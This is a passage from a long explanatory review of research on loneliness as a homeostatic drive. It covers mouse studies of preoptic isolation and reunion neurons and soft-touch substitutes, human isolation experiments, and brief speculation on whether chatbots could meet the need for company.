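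To test hearing and smell, they put a perforated divider across a cage, with one mouse on one side and two of her cagemates on the other. She could hear and smell them but could not make normal physical contact. After three days, the seven mice kept behind dividers showed about as large a rebound as six mice kept alone. So hearing and smelling familiar mice did little or nothing to satisfy the need for company.

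Mice also detect pheromones with an organ in the nose that often requires close contact. The team tested five mutant mice in which this sense does not work properly. These mice had a normal rebound after isolation, and the rebound faded normally during the reunion.

The remaining candidate was touch. Seven mice received an injection of isoguvacine, a drug that dampens touch-sensing neurons outside the brain, an hour before a reunion. Their rebound lasted longer than normal, as if each minute of contact satisfied them less.

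The researchers also bred mice that lacked certain sensory neurons involved in social touch, and these mice had smaller rebounds. Liu and colleagues explain this by proposing that a mouse with a weak sense of touch barely registers the change from company to isolation, so less need builds up. This would resolve an apparent conflict with the drug experiment, which might lead us to expect that a mouse that feels little contact is always short of it. But these mice may also enjoy contact less, and so seek less of it however strong their need is. The drug experiment is easier to interpret because the mice had normal touch until an hour before the test.

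### A cloth tunnel in place of a companion

In the 1950s the psychologist Harry Harlow separated infant monkeys from their mothers and gave them artificial ones. The infants clung to a mother covered in soft cloth and much preferred it to one made of bare wire. Liu and colleagues adapted this experiment for mice, offering each mouse two short plastic tunnels, one lined with soft cloth and one unlined.

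After a day alone, FVB mice ran through a cloth tunnel more often than a bare one. Mice living in a group had no such preference. Isolation did not change the share of crossing time the mice spent in the cloth tunnel, which suggests they sought the feel of the cloth rather than warmth or shelter.

The next experiment tested whether the cloth could replace some of the missing company. After 24 hours alone, each mouse met a cagemate for five minutes. She then ran 30 times through tunnels lined with artificial fur, for about ten minutes in total, and showed a smaller rebound when she met the cagemate again. In other mice, which ran 30 times through bare tunnels, the rebound stayed about the same, so neither the running nor the first meeting can explain the change. Keeping a cloth tunnel in the cage during a day of isolation also reduced the rebound, but a bare tunnel did not.

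The soft tunnels affected the same neurons as real company. Liu and colleagues recorded from these neurons as mice that had been alone for three days ran through the tunnels. Soft touch quieted more than 90 percent of the isolation neurons (at least 14 of 15) and excited about 35 percent of the reunion neurons (about nine or ten of 27), so both percentages are based on few cells. The researchers describe no recording with a bare tunnel, so some of the effect could come from running through any tunnel. The behavioural test did compare soft and bare tunnels, and softness made a difference there.

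The circuit thus responds to soft touch, which normally comes from company, and soft touch can partly satisfy the need when no companion is present. Steve Chang, a neuroscientist at Yale who was not involved in the study, said in The Transmitter's article *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, "It's almost like you can override the system by providing sensory cues". In the drive formula, the quantity the animal keeps near its set point would be closer to soft touch than to hours spent with another mouse.

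Simulated agents can meet a social need by attacking each other, but an attack still requires another agent. A tunnel has no welfare, and a mouse does not have to treat it well to keep it around. If a tunnel can meet part of the need, the need does not by itself direct an animal's attention to how others are doing. The need could encourage good treatment only where the animal depends on companions who might leave or refuse contact.

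But the substitute only reduced the rebound, and the tests do not show whether it would still work after a week. *Amylin-Calcitonin receptor signaling in the medial preoptic area mediates affiliative social behaviors* (Fukumitsu, Kaneko and colleagues, 2022) examines another social signal in the same part of the brain, which was much harder to imitate. Some preoptic neurons in female mice make amylin, a signalling molecule better known as a hormone from the pancreas. After six days alone, the mice no longer made detectable amylin there, and production gradually returned once they lived with others again. A warmed dummy mouse did not maintain production, and neither did three hours a day with a real female or living behind wire mesh inside the group's cage. Amylin production seems to require free contact for much of the day.

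The two studies may disagree partly because of mouse strain. Fukumitsu and colleagues ran these tests on C57 females, and in Liu and colleagues' study C57 mice showed no preference for the cloth tunnel, even after a longer isolation. Sighted FVB mice preferred the cloth and blind C57 mice did not, so eyesight does not explain the difference between strains. The tunnel result may therefore not apply to every strain of mouse, let alone to people.

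### How far the likeness to hunger goes

Liu and colleagues compare their two groups of cells to AgRP and POMC neurons, and the two systems do have much in common. In both, some hypothalamic cells become more active during deprivation and make an animal seek what it lacks, while others promote satisfaction. Many isolation neurons also carry the receptor that POMC and AgRP neurons affect in opposite ways, although the study did not test what the receptor does in isolation neurons.

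In the hunger circuit, AgRP neurons, which signal need, inhibit POMC neurons, which signal satisfaction. Liu and colleagues found inhibition in the opposite direction in the social circuit, from reunion neurons to isolation neurons. BNC2 neurons are a closer match for reunion neurons, because they inhibit AgRP neurons and can respond to the sight and smell of food, much as reunion neurons respond to touch.

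A more important difference is that the body can correct a false cue about food. A dummy calms a hungry baby for a while, but the baby's body keeps running out of energy, and hormones signal this to the brain. The body has no store of company to provide a similar correction, so a substitute may satisfy a social need more easily, and perhaps for longer. Consistent with this difference, Yuki Oka, who studies thirst at the California Institute of Technology, told The Transmitter that lack of company does not kill a mouse, whereas lack of food or water does.

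The experiments also provide little evidence for the upper half of a homeostatic system, in which an animal with too much company tries to get away from it. They show only the correction of a shortage. Switching on the reunion neurons of mice in groups did not make them interact less, although such mice interact so little in a ten-minute test that a further drop would be hard to see.

The amylin neurons fit the hunger model even less well. They were active while mice lived together and went quiet within two hours of isolation, as cells that signal satisfaction might. But when Fukumitsu and colleagues activated them with a drug, mice separated from their group gnawed more often at the partition between them and their cagemates. When the team reduced the amylin receptor in a nearby group of cells, mice gnawed less and made less contact in the first minutes of a reunion. Company therefore seems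 to sustain a signal that makes mice want company. This feedback would strengthen a social habit, and it might help explain why animals that have been alone for a long time sometimes stop trying to find others.

### Other strains, males and strangers

Liu and colleagues used only female animals, with between five and twelve in most experiments. They repeated many of the results in separate batches, which helps, but experiments this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

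Even the ranking of strains by sensitivity to isolation depends on what researchers measure. In a 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues described the rebound in BALB/c and DBA mice as "absent or weak", but the published paper reports a significant rebound in all six strains. Fukumitsu and colleagues chose BALB/c females for their behavioural work because they reacted to isolation and reunion more clearly than C57 females. They counted gnawing at a partition as well as contact afterwards, and C57 females complicated the scoring by mounting their companions.

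In *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) kept female C57 mice alone for three days, then introduced an unfamiliar female for half an hour. The isolated mice investigated the visitor for longer than group-housed mice did, and the pairs made more ultrasonic calls. Eleven of 13 isolated females mounted the visitor, compared with none of 12 group-housed females. In a follow-up experiment, these changes tended to fade after the mice had lived with their sisters again for two weeks.

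The encounter activated many neurons in the preoptic area of isolated females, and the team tagged these cells. Silencing them with a drug in 17 mice reduced investigation, calling and mounting. Like reunion neurons, these neurons are active during contact, but they seem to promote further contact. Zhao and colleagues think they are a different population, because silencing reunion neurons did not reduce social behaviour in FVB mice. They also kept their mice alone for a day after tagging to avoid capturing cells that signal satisfaction.

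When the team killed the tagged neurons instead of silencing them, mounting declined, but the mice investigated visitors and called as much as before. Other circuits may have taken over in the weeks after the cells died, or silencing may have briefly disturbed other regions that control investigation and calling. The researchers favour the first explanation because stimulating the cells in group-housed females increased both behaviours.

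One of their control experiments comes close to an independent test of isolation neurons. The team tagged preoptic cells in five females that had been alone for three days and had not met a visitor, which should have captured cells that isolation itself activates. Silencing these cells later had no detectable effect on social behaviour. But the sample was small, and the method, unlike Liu and colleagues', did not single out excitatory cells. Liu and colleagues also reported changing social behaviour in C57 mice by controlling a genetically marked group of isolation neurons. Still, the negative result is a good reason for another laboratory to attempt a larger replication.

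After three days alone, males spent more time investigating visitors of either sex, but they mounted and called more only if the visitor was female. Preoptic activity also rose only after they met a female, and silencing the tagged cells reduced mounting without affecting investigation or calls. The tagging may have favoured cells involved in mounting, since the males had mounted more beforehand.

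Isolated male mice become more sociable in some tests. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* links this rebound in males to the insular cortex, a region outside the hypothalamus. Other effects of isolation can be opposite in the two sexes. Schamisso (2026), in *Loneliness can rewire the brain to drive alcohol consumption*, reports that isolation made male mice drink more alcohol and females drink less. Any account of how mice respond to isolation therefore has to specify the sex of the animal and the company it meets afterwards.

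Zhao and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the isolated females' behaviour was friendly. Their visitors had been living in groups, with no evident lack of company, and nobody measured whether they welcomed being followed and mounted. In these experiments, as in those on the dorsal raphe, a stronger social need made mice seek more contact, but whether the other mouse benefited is unknown.

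It is also unknown whether people have the same cells, though it is plausible because the hypothalamus is similar across mammals. The closest evidence comes from marmosets, small monkeys that live in families. *Distinct roles of amylin and oxytocin signaling in intrafamilial social behaviors* reports that blocking oxytocin's action in the preoptic area reduced the marmosets' contact with relatives other than infants, without much effect on infant care. Adding amylin increased only how much they carried infants.

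### Whether the need is inborn

Crosses between FVB and C57 mice had larger rebounds than pure C57 mice, so some of the FVB strain's sensitivity passes to its offspring. This adds to the evidence from the six strains that genes affect how strongly a mouse reacts to isolation. Upbringing could still contribute, because mothers of different strains may handle their pups differently. Liu and colleagues did not try swapping newborn pups between FVB and C57 mothers, which would separate the two influences.

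Isolation neurons and reunion neurons belong to cell types with recognisable patterns of gene activity, and they appear in the same place in two strains with different sensitivities. So each mouse probably does not build this circuit from scratch by learning that company is useful. But inherited cells can still need experience before they respond to the right thing, as the BNC2 neurons did with peanut butter. Reunion neurons might similarly come to respond to touch because a pup's first experience of touch comes with milk and warmth.

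The mice in this study had plenty of opportunity to learn that. According to the preprint, they had always lived in close contact with other mice until the researchers separated them at four to five weeks old.

Some of Harlow's monkeys could get milk only from the wire mother, but they still spent most of their time on the cloth one. Food alone therefore did not teach them to value soft contact. If mice are similar, the inborn part of their need for company may be a need for a certain kind of touch, which in nature comes almost entirely from other mice. A young animal could then learn to want particular companions because they provide that touch.

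An experimenter could test this by hand-rearing pups with soft material but no other mice, and recording from their preoptic neurons. If the isolation neurons were active whenever the soft material was gone and inactive while it was there, the inborn need would be for touch. If they stayed active until the pup first met another mouse, however much soft material it had, that would be much stronger evidence for an inborn need for company.

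## People kept alone for ten hours

Unlike mice, people can describe how they feel after time alone. In an experiment published in 2020, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by Livia Tomova and Rebecca Saxe tested whether a day without company makes people crave company, much as a day without food makes them crave food. The work on dorsal raphe neurons in mice had prompted the experiment, and two of the mouse researchers, Gillian Matthews and Kay Tye, joined the team.

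The 40 participants were aged 18 to 40 and had active social lives. The team excluded anyone who lived alone, felt lonely or had an unusually small social network. On one day, each participant stayed alone in a room from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. They gave up their phones and had no email, social media or fiction, but they had food, puzzles, drawing materials and games such as Tetris. On another day they ate nothing for the same ten hours, and on a third they did neither. The order of the three days varied between participants.

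Each day ended with a brain scan. Normally a researcher helps people into the scanner, but that would have given the isolated participants some company just before the test. So they practised getting in beforehand and did it by themselves, while a researcher in a gown and mask "just stood silently by and watched", according to MIT's McGovern Institute.

Participants rated their feelings from 0 to 100 every two hours. By the evening of the isolation day, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than they had that morning. On average they also craved company more and felt less happy and less comfortable. Judging by the test statistics, social craving rose by about 0.8 standard deviations of the individual changes, while food craving during the fast rose by about 2.9. At the end of the day, social craving averaged 66 and food craving 80, and social craving varied more from person to person.

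Some participants may have given the ratings that seemed expected, because they knew the study was about isolation and the questionnaire kept asking how much they wanted company. The scans are less open to this problem, though someone who expects to want company may also pay closer attention to pictures of people together.

### Where the two cravings appeared in the brain

In the scanner, participants looked at captioned photographs of their favourite foods, their favourite ways of spending time with people, and flowers. The team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. They focused mainly on a part of the midbrain that includes the VTA and the neighbouring substantia nigra, both rich in dopamine neurons. They defined this area in two ways, by anatomy and by which parts of each person's midbrain responded most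 to novelty and the prospect of winning money in a separate task.

The table shows where the response to each kind of picture, relative to flowers, differed between the fasting day and the isolation day.

| Region | Food pictures: stronger after fasting? | Social pictures: stronger after isolation? |
|---|---|---|
| Midbrain, defined by anatomy | Yes | No significant difference |
| Midbrain, parts most responsive to reward and novelty | Yes | Yes |
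| Nucleus accumbens | Yes | No significant difference |
| Putamen | Yes | No significant difference |
| Caudate nucleus | No significant difference | Yes |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Yes | No significant difference |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | No significant difference | Yes |

The nucleus accumbens, putamen and caudate nucleus belong to the striatum, the main target of the midbrain's dopamine neurons. The remaining two regions are parts of the cortex that other researchers have linked to craving. Hunger and isolation affected different parts of the striatum and cortex, although the orbitofrontal result only just reached the team's threshold. A search of the whole brain found no overlap between the two effects. The evidence that isolation resembles hunger therefore comes from the midbrain, and even there it depends on how one defines the area.

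A comparison with the ordinary day further weakens the case that isolation works like hunger. If so, isolation should increase the response to pictures of company, but in the midbrain that response was not significantly higher after isolation than on the ordinary day. The response to pictures of food was lower after isolation. The team suggested that going without one thing narrows the brain's interest to that thing by reducing its response to others. But the isolated participants had a fridge full of food, so they may have responded less to pictures of food because they had eaten well.

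People whose midbrains responded more to social pictures after isolation also reported more social craving on a questionnaire just before the scan. The correlation was 0.36, which accounts for about 13 percent of the variation. The correlation with the ratings they gave in the scanner was close to zero. The pattern was reversed for food. The midbrain response to social pictures also correlated with social craving on the ordinary day and the fasting day, so the link reflects how much a person wants company in general and is not specific to isolation.

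The researchers also trained a computer program to tell food from flowers using the pattern of midbrain activity in hungry participants. When tested on scans of isolated participants, it told company from flowers 54.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On scans from the ordinary day, its accuracy was 53.4 percent, which was not significantly different. The program had detected something that food and company have in common, but this result does not show that isolation strengthened it.

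### What a scan can say about craving

Even a clear overlap in the midbrain would be hard to interpret. The area responds to drugs, money and novelty as well as food, and the team used novelty and money to find the part that gave the best result. Activity there is a sign that something matters to a person at that moment, but it does not show that missing company feels like hunger or that the brain tracks social contact the way it tracks energy.

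fMRI also cannot show whether the same cells respond to food and to company. The scanner divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across, each holding many thousands of cells. Two groups of neurons in one cube, one for food and one for company, would look the same as a single group that responds to both. Work in mice makes a shared group plausible. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that isolated mice ate more, and that those that ate most were also the most drawn to company. This pattern might reflect VTA dopamine neurons that respond to both.

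The human experiment also examined a different brain region from the mouse study that inspired it. The mouse effect was in the dorsal raphe, not the VTA. The McGovern Institute notes that the substantia nigra and the mouse dorsal raphe may share evolutionary origins, but a response in the human midbrain is at best indirect support for the finding in mice.

The isolation was probably milder than being alone can be elsewhere, because participants knew exactly when it would end, and all of them lived with other people and could expect to see someone that evening. An isolated mouse has no such assurance. Another limitation is that the MIT team did not test whether isolated people would spend more effort or money to get company, or whether they talked more once they had it. The evidence for a social need in mice is mostly about behaviour, above all the rebound on reunion.

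*The Neurobiological Craving Signature (NCS) predicts social craving* (Defendini, Tomova and Koban, 2026) reanalysed the scans of 30 of the original 40 participants and found somewhat better support for the hunger model. It used a pattern of activity across the whole brain that an earlier project had trained to predict craving for drugs and food. The pattern predicted how much people craved company and how much they craved food, but not how much they liked the flowers. Its response to social pictures was also about 0.46 standard deviations higher after isolation than on the ordinary day, an increase that the midbrain had not shown.

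Defendini and colleagues suggest that the midbrain may filter out what a person does not currently need, while the whole-brain pattern is closer to the experience of craving. Combining signals from the whole brain can also reveal effects too weak to detect in one small region. But the response to social pictures was not significantly higher after isolation than after fasting, and the analysis reused the original participants, so it is not a replication.

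### Tired, lonely and not always looking for company

Later experiments isolated new participants, though Tomova is a co-author of all of them. For *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* (2023), Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues brought 30 young women to a laboratory in Vienna for three eight-hour days. Each woman spent all three days alone in the same room. On one day she had meals and four half-hour calls with friends or family, on another only the meals, and on the third only the calls. This design was better controlled than the one at MIT, where participants fasted at home and the researchers did not set how much company they had.

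Without calls, the women felt about 13 points lonelier on a 100-point scale and wanted contact about 14 points more than on the day with both calls and meals. Without meals, their hunger and desire for food rose by well over 30 points. Hunger did not make the women lonelier, and isolation did not make them hungrier, in contrast to the isolated mice that ate more.

Isolation also made the women feel less energetic and more tired, to about the same degree as going without food, even though they had eaten normally. Boredom explained only part of the effect. Heart rate and levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not change, perhaps because the women knew when the isolation would end.

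Stijovic and colleagues propose that low energy is part of a homeostatic response to a lack of social contact. Hungry people also feel tired, which gives the comparison with hunger some support. But a drive is supposed to push an animal to act, and the isolated women also reported being less motivated and less active. Tiredness might help someone endure isolation, but it is unlikely to help them find company.

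The same researchers then studied 87 adults during the first COVID-19 lockdown in Austria, Germany and Italy. They answered questions on their phones several times a day, and the team compared days without conversation with days that had at least one. As expected, people were slightly lonelier on the days without conversation. But they also wanted contact slightly less, by about 3 points out of 100, and the drop was about twice as large among the most sociable. Stijovic and colleagues connect this with evidence that lonely people can withdraw from others. It is also possible that people went without conversation on days when they did not want any, since they could usually phone someone even in a lockdown.

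Adolescents also became lonelier without wanting more company. Tomova, Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, kept 40 people aged 16 to 19 alone for up to four hours and varied the finishing time by half an hour so that nobody could predict it exactly. After three hours, loneliness had risen by about one standard deviation. The researchers had predicted that craving for company would rise too, but it did not change. Towner, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Increased threat learning after social isolation in human adolescents*, report from the same experiment that craving was lower than in an earlier session without isolation.

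Loneliness rose in all four groups, but the desire for company rose only in the two that spent eight or ten hours alone in a laboratory. Four hours may be too short for the desire to build up, or loneliness may not reliably produce it. If the second explanation is right, the hunger model is missing a step, because a lonely person would not necessarily look for company.

The adolescents became more responsive to rewards. In one task they chose whether to press a button rapidly to earn points, and they decided faster after total isolation than in the earlier session. They earned pictures of people in some rounds and of landscapes in others, and the effect was not limited to pictures of people. They also learned faster which of two slot machines paid out more often. These results suggest a broader appetite for reward than the MIT scans did.

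Isolation also made the adolescents quicker to learn about threats. Towner and colleagues showed them two coloured shapes, one of which came with a metallic screech half the time. After isolation, they rated that shape more unpleasant and anxiety-inducing than they had in the first session. This fits John Cacioppo's idea that loneliness is an alarm that makes people watch for danger. However, the session without isolation always came first, so repeating the tasks may account for some of the change in both learning and reward.

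### What counts as company

If people regulate contact, experiments should be able to show what their brains register as contact. The Vienna experiment gives partial evidence about calls. On days with only meals, loneliness rose by about 3 points an hour. Four calls, totalling two hours, with people the participants had chosen slowed the rise to about 1.2 points an hour but did not stop it. The desire for contact followed the same pattern. Snacks and a lunch kept hunger level all day, so the calls were less effective against loneliness than the food was against hunger.

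Written messages also seem to make isolation less lonely, without removing its other effects. In a second isolation session, the adolescents could keep their phones and laptops. They spent about 47 percent of it in contact with others, nearly all by instant message and mostly with friends. Only three made voice calls and two made video calls. Their loneliness rose by 0.63 standard deviations, compared with 1.04 in the session without devices. Their mood fell just as much in both sessions, and Towner and colleagues found no significant difference in threat learning.

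None of these participants could touch anyone, yet calls and messages eased their loneliness. For isolated mice, hearing and smelling cagemates through a divider had done little or nothing to reduce the rebound. People may need touch less because language lets them keep up a relationship at a distance. But the two studies measured different things, since the mice could not report loneliness and nobody measured a rebound in the adolescents. Touch could still satisfy something in people that messages cannot, and testing this would require an experiment that adds touch to conversation.

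The phone session is limited evidence about substitutes for company, because some of the relief may have come from entertainment. A phone also offers videos, music and games, and boredom rose much less when the adolescents had one. Tomova and colleagues did not include a session in which participants had their devices but could not contact anyone, which would have separated the effects of entertainment and social contact.

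Having company available may also matter. In the lockdown study, people who lived alone were lonelier on days without conversation, while people who lived with others were not, on average. Stijovic and colleagues suggest that it helps to know someone is there if needed. People seem to take account of the company they expect as well as the company they have had, which a detector that only added up minutes of conversation would not do.

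### A partner with no welfare of its own

A chatbot can exchange messages much like those that filled the adolescents' second session, and it is always available. To show that it satisfies the social need, a trial would have to compare it with texting a person and with equally absorbing entertainment that involves no conversation, then measure how much people want company afterwards. A chatbot might lower loneliness for an hour by distracting someone, as a good film does, and leave the desire for company as strong as before. The trial would show that it satisfied the need only if it reduced that desire, as the soft tunnels reduced the rebound in mice.

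If a chatbot can satisfy at least part of a person's need for company, and the chatbot has no welfare, then the person could satisfy that part of the need without making anyone else better off. The person would not have to listen, share or apologise to keep the chatbot's company, because it has no needs and will not leave.

How much this matters for kindness depends on which of the three accounts is right. If the link is instrumental, people help others to keep their company, so those who can get company from a machine should become less helpful, especially towards people they do not otherwise depend on. If the link is developmental, adults who already care about friends and family should go on caring about them, but a child who turned to a chatbot in place of playmates would have fewer chances to form that concern. If social need and concern are separate drives, a chatbot could change how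 much time people spend together without changing how much they care. A trial could test the instrumental prediction by giving lonely adults a chatbot for some weeks and recording how often they helped strangers and friends.

However, a person may feel less lonely because they believe someone understands them and cares how they are. If the comfort fades once they learn that the messages come from a machine, then part of what they need is another mind's concern. This would fit Baumeister and Leary's view that people need relationships in which each person cares about the other. Even so, wanting to receive concern is different from feeling concern for others. An experimenter could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the belief by sending the same messages to two groups and telling only one group that a person wrote them.

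The isolation experiments cannot settle any of this, because none of them reports whether being alone made participants treat others better or worse.

### Do people have a set point?

The experiments so far only deprived people of company, so they could not test whether people who have had too much company look for time alone. The social affiliation model, a psychological theory that compares the need for company to the regulation of calories, predicts that they do. According to *The role of state feelings of loneliness*, the model also predicts that someone in unwanted solitude will soon look for contact, while someone who has chosen solitude will tend to stay alone.

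*Alternating time spent on social interactions and solitude in healthy older adults* (Luo, Pauly and colleagues, 2022) looked for such corrections in everyday life. For three weeks, 118 people in Switzerland aged 65 to 94 recorded their conversations as they happened. After an hour more alone than usual, their next conversation was 0.6 minutes longer than usual. After an hour more in conversation than usual, they spent about 17 more minutes alone. Both changes are in the direction expected if people have a set point, but both are very small compared with the ordinary variation in a person's day.

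Other explanations could produce the same pattern. Luo and colleagues counted sleep as solitude, so a long dinner with friends followed by a night's sleep would look like a correction. They think people need both to belong and to save energy, and retreat after long conversations partly because talking is tiring. In Vienna, however, solitude left people tired. Solitude may restore people's energy when they choose it but drain them when it is imposed, which a theory based only on hours of contact would not predict.

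Choice also made a difference in the largest of these diary studies, *Balance between solitude and socializing* (Weinstein, Vuorre and colleagues, 2023). In it, 178 British and American adults reconstructed each day for up to three weeks. On days when they spent more of their time alone, they felt lonelier and less satisfied, but also less stressed and freer to be themselves. When they had chosen to be alone, the link with loneliness was weaker and the link with lower satisfaction was no longer significant.

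The researchers found no ideal amount of solitude, though they had expected a tipping point, with well-being falling on either side of it. Across the whole range, more time alone went with more loneliness and less stress. The analysis let the effect of solitude vary from person to person, so differences between people would not necessarily have hidden a tipping point. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one, and many people cannot arrange their days around how much company they want.

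Other results from the same diaries fit the idea of a set point better. People who spent more time alone over the three weeks were not lonelier overall, which is what we would expect if they needed less company. Participants also reported whether they had had too little or too much time alone, and on more sociable days they tended to report a greater shortage. People therefore seem to notice when they have had too much company, which the mouse experiments barely tested.

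In the MIT data, the size of someone's social network predicted neither how much they craved company after ten hours alone nor how strongly their midbrain responded. This does not support the idea that people used to more company have higher set points and so miss it more, though the team had recruited only well-connected people. Those who craved company most after isolation also tended to crave food most after fasting, with a correlation of 0.64. Some people may feel every shortage more keenly, or they may just choose higher numbers on a scale.

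Explaining any of this by personal set points risks being circular, because if a researcher infers a person's set point from how much company they choose, any choice will seem to fit. A fair test would first estimate how much contact each person prefers, using several ordinary weeks. One group would then spend ten hours alone and another ten hours in constant company, after which both would be free to do as they liked. If people have set points, those who usually see few others should find the day alone easier and the day in company harder, and everyone should afterwards move back towards their usual level.

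## When the need stays unmet

If people help others to get company, those who have gone without it should be kinder than usual, just as a hungry animal works harder for food. Of the three accounts of kindness, only the instrumental link predicts this.

The drive formula shows when the prediction should hold. In the earlier example, an animal with a set point of four hours gained 5β from its second hour of contact but only 1β from its fourth. If helping a stranger has a probability p of winning an hour of company, the help is worth p × 5β to the deprived animal and p × 1β to the nearly satisfied one. If p is the same for both and above zero, the deprived animal should be willing to give up more to help. If p is zero, neither should help. But if the deprived animal sees a one-in-ten chance of winning company and the other sees an eight-in-ten chance, helping is worth 0.5β to the deprived animal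 and 0.8β to the other, so the deprived animal should help less.

A fall in kindness after long isolation would therefore not by itself refute the instrumental link. We would also need to know whether the isolated individual had any reason to think helping would lead to acceptance.

### Mice after weeks alone

Mice that have been alone for a few days seek extra contact when they are reunited with others. In *The neuropeptide Tac2 controls a distributed brain state*, Zelikowsky, Hui and colleagues (2018) isolated male mice for two weeks, then put a submissive male into each one's home cage. They did the same with males that had lived in groups. The isolated mice attacked the intruder, while the group-housed mice left it alone.

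The isolated mice also took longer to get over a fright. Both groups froze when a disk expanded overhead like an approaching predator, and when they heard a tone they had learned to associate with a shock. The group-housed mice stopped freezing when the disk or tone stopped, but the isolated mice stayed frozen. Isolated mice also approached an unfamiliar mouse sooner than group-housed mice did, but spent less time interacting with it. A single day of isolation caused none of the changes the team tested for.

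Zelikowsky and colleagues traced these effects to a gene called Tac2, which neurons use to make the signalling molecule neurokinin B. Two weeks of isolation raised the gene's activity roughly three- to eightfold in parts of the hypothalamus, the amygdala and the BNST, the region near the amygdala that contributes to lasting responses to threat. Osanetant, a drug that blocks the receptor for neurokinin B, sharply reduced the isolated mice's attacks when given 20 minutes before the test. It did not reduce the aggression males show after sexual experience, so it does not simply make mice passive.

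Other mice received osanetant every day while they were alone and none on the day of the test. They were no more aggressive than mice that had lived in groups. They also rejoined their former cagemates without any fighting, whereas isolated mice that had not received the drug attacked theirs. This last observation is the most relevant to kindness because the victims were familiar companions, but the paper gives no figures for it.

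Fear does not seem to explain the attacks. Blocking the receptor in the dorsomedial hypothalamus stopped the aggression but not the prolonged freezing, while blocking it in the BNST stopped the freezing but not the aggression.

It is less clear that an unmet need for company explains the effects of long isolation. The team also made group-housed mice aggressive by giving them extra copies of Tac2 and stimulating the neurons that express it. Osanetant shortened freezing in mice that had received foot shocks, which suggests that neurokinin B is part of a general response to stress. Long isolation may therefore make male mice aggressive because it is stressful, whether or not they still want company.

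Females react differently. Grammer, Dryer and colleagues (2026), in *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice*, kept adolescent females alone for four weeks from the age of six weeks. They then put each one in a chamber connected by a narrow tunnel to a second chamber that held another mouse. The tunnel let the researchers see a mouse hesitate, which they would have missed by measuring only the time the mice spent together.

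The isolated females approached the other mouse less often, and when they did, it tended to be facing away. They hid in the tunnel or backed out of it more, and they froze more when the other mouse sniffed them. A statistical model using only posture and movement classified mice as having lived in isolation or in a group with 77 percent accuracy. Grammer and colleagues found that aggression did not account for the drop in approaches.

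The team then used a drug to silence neurons that run from the front upper part of the BNST to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. With these neurons silenced, mice approached others less but were no more fearful or hesitant. In recordings from the same pathway, about twice as many cells responded to social approach as to social fear. So a mouse's motivation to approach others and its fear of them seem to depend at least partly on different cells, and isolation affects both.

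Grammer and colleagues conclude that this pathway governs the loss of motivation after isolation, but their evidence does not fully support this. Silencing the pathway also reduced approaches in group-housed mice, so mice may need it to approach each other whether or not they have been isolated. The researchers recorded only from isolated mice, so they could not tell whether isolation changes the pathway's activity. Stimulating this part of the BNST in isolated mice did not make them more sociable.

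The paper calls approaching another mouse to sniff it "prosocial initiation", so here too "prosocial" means affiliation. Neither team gave isolated mice a chance to help another animal. Their results show that long isolation can make mice worse companions, the opposite of what we would expect from a simple version of the instrumental link.

### A set point that moves

These results are also a problem for the comparison with hunger. Weeks of underfeeding do not make a mouse afraid of food, so the comparison does not explain why weeks of isolation make it avoid or attack other mice.

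Lee, Chen and Tye proposed in *The neural circuitry of social homeostasis* (2021) that the set point adapts when a shortage of company lasts long enough. An animal that has been alone for weeks comes to expect little contact, and when it returns to its group, the amount it used to want is now too much.

In the running example, suppose the set point falls from four hours a day to one, so the drive becomes D = (1 − c)². The second hour of contact then has a value of −1β instead of 5β, and the third −3β instead of 3β. An animal that hides from its companions or drives them away would be correcting a surplus of contact. The lower set point could explain why Zelikowsky's isolated males approached a stranger quickly but soon lost interest, since a small need is quickly satisfied.

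The proposal does not explain every change, since a lower set point for company would not make a mouse stay frozen after a disk has disappeared. The proposal also implies that an animal that has adapted should be comfortable alone. Some people do seem to settle into solitude, but others stay lonely for years, which would not happen if their set points had fallen to match their circumstances.

Other explanations for the avoidance don't require the set point to move. The review *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* suggests that long isolation leaves an animal so vigilant and reactive to stress that its opioid system can no longer respond normally to company. The animal might still need contact but get little comfort from it. Alternatively, a mouse may want company less because it has lost the amylin signal that company sustains.

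Personal set points already risk making the hunger model circular, and a moving set point adds to that risk. If an isolated animal avoids company, a supporter of the model can always say that the animal's set point has dropped.

Fever shows how to test whether a set point has shifted. During a fever the body regulates itself around a higher temperature, so a person at 38 degrees may shiver if the fever is still rising and will sweat if they get hotter than the new set point. Likewise, an isolated mouse with a lower social set point should seek contact when it has less than that amount and avoid contact when it has more. The isolation neurons that Liu and colleagues found offer a more direct test. If the set point has fallen, these neurons should become less active while the mouse is still alone. If they stay active in a mouse that avoids others, the need is still there and something else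 is overriding it.

Neither Zelikowsky and colleagues nor Grammer and colleagues recorded from those cells. For now, the shifting set point is a reasonable hypothesis that would preserve the hunger model, but the behaviour it was meant to explain cannot also count as evidence for it.

### Students who expect to end up alone

Most evidence about long isolation in people comes from those who did not volunteer for an experiment. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review of how the brain comes to treat company as good or bad, notes that solitary confinement is linked to aggression and loss of emotional control. But prisons isolate people who may already have been violent, and confinement takes away much more than company. Psychologists studying helping under controlled conditions have mostly used brief experiences of rejection.

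In one common method, students take a personality test and receive false feedback. Some are told that their friends will drift away and that they will probably end up alone. Others are told that they will have lasting relationships, or that they will have many accidents, which is bad news unrelated to being alone. The experimenters reveal the deception at the end.

Twenge, Ciarocco and colleagues used this method in some of the seven experiments in *Social exclusion decreases prosocial behavior* (2007). In others, they told students that the other participants had rejected them. Excluded students gave less money to a student fund, were less willing to volunteer for more experiments, helped less after a mishap and cooperated less in a game with another student. They found that reduced empathy explained the drop in helping better than bad mood or low self-esteem did. If so, exclusion weakened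 the students' concern for others, at least briefly.

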